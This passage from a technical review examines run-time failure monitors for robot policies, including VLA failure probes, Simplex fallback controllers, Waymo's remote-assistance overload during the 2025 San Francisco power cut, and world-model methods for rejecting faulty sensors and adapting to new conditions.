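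Some of this accuracy may come from recognising the task, because some tasks fail more often than others. SAFE's evaluation cuts all runs of a task to the length of the shortest, so run length can't be used to tell which of them failed, but differences in failure rate between tasks remain. On SAFE's published simulation data, Li, Fan and colleagues found that a predictor given only each task's failure rate had an AUROC of 0.84. That predictor would not work on unseen tasks, so SAFE's result on those tasks is better evidence that the activations carry information about failure and not just about the task.

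Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested a probe under a change in appearance. A black rectangle over part of the camera image reduced OpenVLA's success from 57 to 17 runs out of 100. Within the failed runs, the probe distinguished steps shortly before a failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.97. The AUROC fell to 0.69 when the image was instead shifted sideways, which the probe had not trained on.

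Even the 0.97 is too optimistic for new runs, because the training and test runs began from the same simulated states. With a threshold at the 95th percentile of its scores, the probe also raised 3.3 warnings per undisturbed episode. Some of those may have been correct, since the policy failed in 43 of 100 undisturbed runs. Mahato and Ren also report no failures in 100 runs with altered image colours. An error in the experiment seems more likely than the new colours preventing the policy's usual failures, so this result is not a reliable example of harmless novelty.

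### Training and calibrating on perturbed runs

If clutter on the table raises SAFE's score even when the robot succeeds, a threshold set using uncluttered tables will cause false alarms. If a change lowers the score, the monitor will miss failures.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds deliberately perturbed runs, which can be used to train the probe, set the threshold, or both. In simulation, the researchers placed irrelevant objects on the table or reworded the instruction, then ran the policy again and recorded whether it succeeded. On a real arm, they also used clutter, new backgrounds, new objects and combinations of visual and verbal changes. When collecting training runs in simulation, they rejected any in which the arm's path nearly duplicated an earlier one.

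The simulation tests used LIBERO-Plus, with 2,406 runs for each policy. The real-robot tests included new tasks and objects, different lighting and altered starting positions. The table compares SAFE with the full SAFECAST method and with a version that changes only the threshold. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. "Area" is the paper's ROC-AUC, and both measures are averages over 30 random seeds.

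| Policy | F1: always guess failure | F1: SAFE | F1: SAFECAST | Area: SAFE | Area: new threshold only | Area: SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

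The area figures differ from the usual AUROC. A standard ROC curve plots the share of failures caught against the share of successes wrongly flagged, as the threshold falls from above every score to below every score. It runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the area under it is 0.5 for a random score. Rajaprakash and colleagues instead vary α, the target false alarm rate of the conformal threshold, and their detailed results imply that the table's figures cover only the part of the curve between α = 0.1 and α = 0.9. Always guessing failure produces the single point (1, 1), which has no width, so its area is 0 instead of the usual 0.5.

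A value below 0.5 therefore does not mean that a monitor is worse than chance, and a higher value does not necessarily mean that its scores are better. Suppose a monitor's score is random, so that it always catches the same share of failures as it flags successes. If varying α moves the share of successes flagged from 0.4 to 0.9, the area is

(0.9² − 0.4²)/2 = 0.325.

If new calibration data make that share range from 0.2 to 0.95, the area rises to 0.43, although the score is still random.

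A wider range of false alarm rates may explain part of the improvement. For π0 in simulation, changing only the threshold raised the area from 0.33 to 0.44, almost as much as the full method did. The probe and its scores for each run stayed the same, so SAFE's standard AUROC, which uses each run's highest score, would not have changed. The new threshold could have brought some real benefit, because it varies over the run and its shape also depends on the calibration data, but the area figures cannot separate that benefit from the effect of the wider range.

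The largest gain, from 0.59 to 0.80 for OpenVLA, is also uncertain. Its p-value was 0.026, but correcting for 12 comparisons requires a value below about 0.004. The full method's other three gains passed this test. However, the test compares random seeds, so it does not show how much the results would vary with a new set of robot runs.

F1, which does not depend on the area calculation, improved in all four cases. At α = 0.1, a more realistic setting than the average over all values of α, it rose from 0.81 to 0.90 for π0 in simulation and from 0.88 to 0.94 for OpenVLA. These gains are better evidence that perturbed runs help. For π0 on the real robot, F1 at the same setting rose only from 0.17 to 0.30, which implies that SAFE detected roughly one failure in ten and SAFECAST one in five. The threshold for that robot was based on at most 14 ordinary successful runs and 9 perturbed ones. Averaged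 over all settings, both methods had a lower F1 than a monitor that always predicts failure, though such a monitor would be useless in practice.

Simulated training data can partly make up for a shortage of real runs. A probe trained in simulation, with its threshold set on perturbed real runs, had an F1 of 0.52 on the real robot, compared with 0.48 for a probe trained and calibrated only on real runs.

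### Does this require knowing the change in advance?

Choosing perturbations seems to require anticipating changes, which run-time monitoring was supposed to avoid. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do worse under perturbations unlike the ones they collected.

The simulated results partly address this objection. The added runs contained only extra objects and reworded instructions, while LIBERO-Plus also moves the camera, changes the lighting and alters the robot's starting pose. The monitor still improved overall, so the perturbations in the added runs do not have to match later changes exactly. A probe may learn what the policy's activations look like when a grasp has gone wrong, whatever the cause. But the main results combine all the changes in LIBERO-Plus, so they do not show whether the monitor improved on each kind of change missing from the added runs.

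The monitor generally did worse when Rajaprakash and colleagues used pooled sets of changes in lighting, table texture and grammar than when they used the original two kinds of perturbation. The main exception was the area measure for π0. Adding perturbations therefore does not always help, and engineers have to choose suitable ones. None of the perturbations altered mechanics such as friction or motor strength, so the results do not show whether the probe would detect a failure caused by a weak motor.

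A novelty monitor doesn't need such a list, so it is useful alongside a failure predictor. An alarm from the novelty monitor can warn an operator that the failure predictor's threshold may no longer be reliable, even when the predicted risk of failure is low.

### Newer monitors and reinforcement learning

*RoboMonitor* (autumn 2026) describes a monitor designed to need fewer labelled failures. It first learns from unlabelled robot runs, using images from several cameras, the robot's state and its actions. It then learns from a smaller labelled set to recognise the current phase of the task, failure and completion. At run time, it needs only images.

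In November 2026, the Technical University of Munich announced a VLA-controlled robot that assesses whether it can perform a task and stops when it is unsure (*“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations*, idw, 2026). The announcement describes work by Römer and colleagues but gives no detection or false alarm rates, so it does not show how reliably the robot recognises its limits.

When the studies above altered the robot's conditions, they did so from the start of a run, so they don't show how soon a failure predictor responds to a sudden change mid-task. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) would make it possible to test this, because it includes 20 kinds of mid-task change, such as camera failures, delays and moved objects.

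All the policies in these tests learned by imitation, and Römer and colleagues leave policies trained by reinforcement learning to future work. Some of the methods would be hard to transfer. STAC requires a policy that plans several actions ahead, but many reinforcement learning policies choose one action at a time. OpenVLA does too, so *SAFE* could not apply STAC to it. FIPER's entropy score needs a policy that samples its actions, so it would not work with one that always gives the same action for the same observation.

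Probes and vision-language models have fewer requirements. Any neural network has activations to probe, and a vision-language model that monitors progress needs only video and a task description. Many reinforcement learning agents also learn to estimate the value of each state. A fall in that estimate could warn of failure, but the agent learns both the estimate and the policy under training conditions, so a sudden change could make both wrong.

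## What should happen after an alarm?

Even a correct, early alarm prevents harm only if something acts on it. Hodge and colleagues therefore include an "update strategy" in the development of safety-critical systems, in which engineers decide before deployment what the system will do immediately after an alarm, how they will assess the alarm, and how they will correct the cause. The system can stop, switch to another controller, ask a person, or disregard a suspect sensor. It can also learn the new conditions, but that takes far longer. Each of these responses relies on some part of the system still working after the change.

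### Stopping

Stopping is a good response to an alarm if the machine can still stop under the changed conditions and is safe standing still. A robot arm can usually stop by holding its position, but a drone that switches off its rotors falls, and a walking robot that freezes mid-step may topple.

A change in mechanics can also spoil the stop itself. The braking distance of a car at speed *v* is roughly

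*v*²/(2μ*g*),

where μ is the friction coefficient and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 10 metres per second, the car needs about 7 metres on a dry road (μ = 0.7) and 51 metres on ice (μ = 0.1). If the monitor detects the ice only when the car begins to brake for a junction, the alarm comes too late.

Stopping leaves the task unfinished, and a stopped machine can get in people's way. An operator has to weigh these drawbacks for false alarms as well as correct ones.

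### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture keeps a second controller ready to take over. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, such as a learned policy; a simple safe controller; and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines.

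The switch to the safe controller has to happen while that controller can still recover. In the earlier balancing task, the pole's tilt grows by 20% per step without a push. Suppose the safe controller can push the pole back by at most 1 degree per step. It can reduce a tilt *x* only if 0.2*x* is less than 1, so it can recover from any tilt below 5 degrees. Control engineers call the set of recoverable states the region of attraction.

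If the learned policy stops correcting the pole at a tilt of 2 degrees, the tilt reaches 4.98 degrees after five steps and 5.97 after six, so the monitor has five steps to switch. It only checks whether the tilt is approaching the limit, so it does not have to identify the cause.

A change in mechanics can move that limit. If a fault halves the motor's strength, the safe controller can push by only 0.5 degrees and recover only from tilts below 2.5 degrees. The pole passes 2.5 degrees on the second step. A monitor that still used the old limit would hand over control too late for the safe controller to recover the pole. A faulty tilt sensor causes a different problem, because the safe controller may depend on the same reading as the policy.

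In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) also point out that a monitor interrupts the policy more often than necessary if engineers can't prove how far the system can recover. If they can prove recovery only from up to 3 degrees when the true limit is 5, for example, the monitor has to switch at 3. The paper's design has several safe controllers and computes the recoverable region for the current context while the robot is running. It kept the system safe when the researchers injected faults, and it also protected a controller trained by imitation.

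A fallback also lets engineers replace the learned policy without repeating the safety argument, if that argument rests on the monitor and the safe controller. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions for such a replacement.

Safe control also doesn't guarantee that the agent completes its task. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), work on fallbacks has concentrated on requirements such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A vehicle can meet these requirements and still be unable to reach its remaining checkpoints.

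### Asking a person

A person may understand a situation that no controller was designed for, but they can help only if they are available and the machine can wait for them. A power cut in San Francisco tested both conditions.

Waymo's driverless taxis can send questions to remote assistants. Waymo's *Advice, not control* explains that the assistants answer these requests but do not drive the cars or watch them continuously, and that a car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. A message typically took a quarter of a second or less to travel one way, so the connection added little delay.

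These cars are not pure reinforcement learning agents, and Waymo itself set the rule about asking for confirmation, as a precaution during early deployment. The case is still relevant because any machine that stops and waits for help can run into the same difficulty.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped abruptly at these lights with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of intersections.

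The cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent an assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and these requests came in faster than the assistants could answer them.

Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a more detailed account. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some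 of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the total overstates how often cars were stuck at dark signals.

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that people had to retrieve the stopped cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

### One change, many requests

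Waymo's assistants could cope with ordinary requests because different cars usually need help at different times. A power cut removes that independence.

Suppose an operator has 200 cars and ten assistants, and each request takes one minute to answer. If each car requests help about once every 50 minutes, about four assistants are busy on average. If the requests are independent, more than ten assistants are needed at once well under 1% of the time.

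Now suppose a power cut makes each car request help after every 10 minutes of driving. The 200 cars would initially send 20 requests per minute, but the assistants can answer only 10. The queue grows until 100 cars are driving and 100 are stuck, each for about 10 minutes, because 100 driving cars send only 10 requests per minute. Testing a single car with an assistant standing by would not reveal this problem, however often engineers repeated the test.

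The event that causes requests for help can also disable that help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. Waymo had begun returning cars to its depot at about 3 pm because its own facilities were losing power. The company's telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported that city staff called the line 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

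Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. In his view, Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. An operator who waits for the queue to form has to deal with the cars already stuck in traffic.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Because the alert monitors the whole fleet, it can detect a change that no single car could identify. One request might concern a single broken light, but fifty within a few minutes suggest a power cut. Waymo can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

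That remedy applies to power cuts. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The same month, it recalled its cars over closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The company corrected the fault with a software update.

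### Acting without a suspect sensor

An agent with a world model can sometimes keep acting without the observations that triggered the alarm. WISER, a method that Zollicoffer and colleagues developed at Georgia Tech, uses the model's surprise to decide which input to ignore. It has two versions.

When an agent has several sensors, WISER looks for the combination of readings that gives the least surprise. Suppose glare blinds a car's camera, and the surprise is 9.0 with all sensors, 8.7 without the laser scanner and 1.2 without the camera. WISER drops the camera, and the policy acts on the compressed state computed from the other sensors. Seven sensors have 127 combinations, so the researchers use a faster search, which usually gave driving scores similar to those from trying every combination. They also switch off random sensors during training, because otherwise a missing sensor would itself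 cause surprise.

If an agent has only one sensor and so can't switch to another, WISER reconstructs each image without using the world model's history and rejects the image if the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above its normal average. While WISER is rejecting images, the policy acts on the state that the world model predicts. Once an image passes the test, WISER realigns the model's history with what the sensor now shows.

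Predictions drift away from reality, so the agent can rely on them only briefly. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that is wrong about its heading by 1 degree will be almost 0.9 metres off course after five seconds. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest using the time for a cautious action, such as pulling over.

They tested both versions with DreamerV3 agents in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the tests with several sensors, they corrupted up to five and always left at least one working. The ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below as more sensors failed, while WISER's fell only slightly. An agent trained with random noise did about as well as WISER under that kind of noise. When the faulty sensors delivered old images, every method lost performance. In the tests with one sensor, corrupting more of the images did more harm than corrupting them more strongly. Drift could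 explain this, since the agent has to rely on predictions for longer when more images are corrupted.

The paper presents its driving scores as graphs. Its table of results comes from a different test, in which the researchers applied the rejection method to Cosmos Predict 2.5, a video generation model. They corrupted the input video and rated the quality of the video the model produced from it.

| Corruption | Cosmos alone | With rejection |
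|---|---|---|
| Colour fringes | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| Random noise | 0.767 | 0.810 |
| Glare | 0.726 | 0.809 |
| Jitter | 0.719 | 0.812 |
| Occlusion | 0.787 | 0.810 |
| Average | 0.755 | 0.810 |

The average improvement of about 7% is in how good the video looks, so it does not mean that a car with WISER drives 7% better.

### A faulty sensor or a changed world

Choosing the readings with the least surprise favours those that agree with the existing world model. This helps when a sensor is faulty but does harm when the model is out of date.

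When the lock no longer accepts the yellow key, the world model predicts an open door but the camera shows a closed one. If the agent's other sensors do not register the door, dropping the camera reduces the surprise, and the agent walks into the door as though it had opened. The single-sensor version would probably accept this picture, because closed doors are familiar, but it might reject a picture of a fallen tree on the road that the car needs to avoid.

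The tests corrupted the agents' sensors but did not change the rules of the environment. On their project page, Zollicoffer and colleagues say the work covers one part of adaptation to novelty, in which transitions become noisy. The paper's introduction is broader and lists new classes of objects alongside noise and transmission errors. An agent can safely ignore a new object only if the object is irrelevant to the task.

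Comparing sensors can help distinguish the two cases. If the camera shows an obstacle and the laser scanner does not, the camera is more likely to be at fault. If both show it, the obstacle is probably real. The comparison can mislead, because fog degrades both sensors, and only a camera can detect that a traffic light is dark. A cautious test may show which case applies. For example, a car can brake gently to check its grip, and the agent at the door can try the key again.

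The table gives some examples of how the response depends on the change.

| Change | Reasonable first response | Response that could make things worse |
|---|---|---|
| One of several cameras freezes | Ignore that camera | Retrain the policy on the frozen picture |
| Someone knocks the only camera | Stop until an engineer has measured its new position | Keep moving on predictions alone |
| A drone's rotor weakens | Land with a controller designed for a weak rotor | Switch off the motors |
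| A lock stops accepting its key | Ask for help or look for another key | Ignore the picture of the closed door |

### Learning the new rules

If the environment has changed permanently, the old policy may never work again. Policies that infer the mechanics as they run can adjust to some changes without retraining, but other changes, such as a door that now needs a different key, require a new plan.

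Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, built WorldCloner for this purpose. Its policy is a neural network, but its world model is a list of rules. Each rule has a condition, an action and an effect. For example, a rule might be that if the agent has the yellow key, faces the locked door and uses the key, the door unlocks. The conditions are ranges of values, such as a range of positions. The system widens a range when it observes the same effect in a new place, and splits it when the effect differs.

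After training, WorldCloner keeps both the policy and the rules fixed until the agent's experience contradicts a rule twice in a row, or until predictions repeatedly fail in the same state. It then resumes learning. It needs only one observation to correct the rule, which then predicts that using the yellow key has no effect.

The policy changes more slowly. It trains on 60% real experience and 40% imagined experience generated by the corrected rules. In the imagined runs, the agent repeatedly reaches the door with the yellow key and cannot get through, so the policy gradually stops favouring that route and explores more. The rules cannot predict that the blue key works until the agent has tried it in the real environment. After that, imagined runs help the policy learn the new route.

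Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with DreamerV2 and with PPO, which has no world model. PPO and DreamerV2 had no novelty detector, so they kept learning throughout. Before the key changed, all three agents earned about 0.97 per run, close to the maximum of 1. After the change, the old route earned nothing because the door stayed shut. All three eventually recovered to about 0.97. The table shows how many steps in the changed environment each agent needed to reach 95% of its final performance, averaged over three runs.

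| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blue key replaces the yellow one | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | did not adapt | 83,000 |

WorldCloner needed 40 to 56% fewer steps than PPO. DreamerV2 recovered faster from the change of key, but it used 382 million policy updates compared with WorldCloner's 1.63 million, which would matter for a robot with a small computer. WorldCloner's rules also had the advantage of exact labels for objects, colours, positions and locks, which the grid world supplies but a robot's camera would not.

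The change in the last row does no harm, because it only opens a shortcut and the old route around the lava still works. DreamerV2 did not find the shortcut in 2.5 million steps. Its world model still predicted that lava was deadly, so its policy avoided the lava and never collected the evidence that would have corrected the model. PPO and WorldCloner varied their actions enough to discover the shortcut, but took more than 25,000 steps to react.

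Balloch's thesis compares eleven exploration methods on changed grid worlds and simulated robots. Methods that add randomness or explicitly reward varied behaviour adapted best overall. NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights, did well both after the change of key and after a walking robot's thighs became longer. The thesis measures recovery speed only in runs that mastered the task both before and after the change, so a method that often fails to recover can still look fast.

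Learning the new conditions can also erase useful old knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. For example, an agent that learns about the blue key should not forget how to walk. WorldCloner limits forgetting by changing only the rules that failed. For agents that learn from images, Balloch trained a world model to represent named concepts, such as whether a mug is in the microwave. The model identified these concepts correctly 91.9% of the time on average, and it retained them much better than an ordinary world model did when adapting to new tasks.

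### The danger of learning on the job

Even the faster methods are much too slow for an immediate response. WorldCloner took 980,000 steps to learn about one key in a small grid, which at ten actions per second would be 27 hours of continuous operation. During most of that time the agent would perform worse than it did before the change.

It would also deliberately risk mistakes, because exploration means trying actions whose results are unknown. An agent that steps into lava in the grid world starts again, but a robot that falls down a staircase while exploring may be too damaged to try again.

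Retraining in a simulator avoids these accidents, but someone first has to find out what changed and reproduce it. Retraining on recorded data requires data from the changed environment, as Balloch points out, so a system has to operate there, probably badly, while it collects them.

One compromise is to let a person or a safe controller gather the data while the policy is kept from controlling the system. Engineers can then retrain the policy, test it and return it to service with the same fallback in place. They also have to check the fallback, because the change that broke the policy may have reduced the range of states from which the safe controller can recover.
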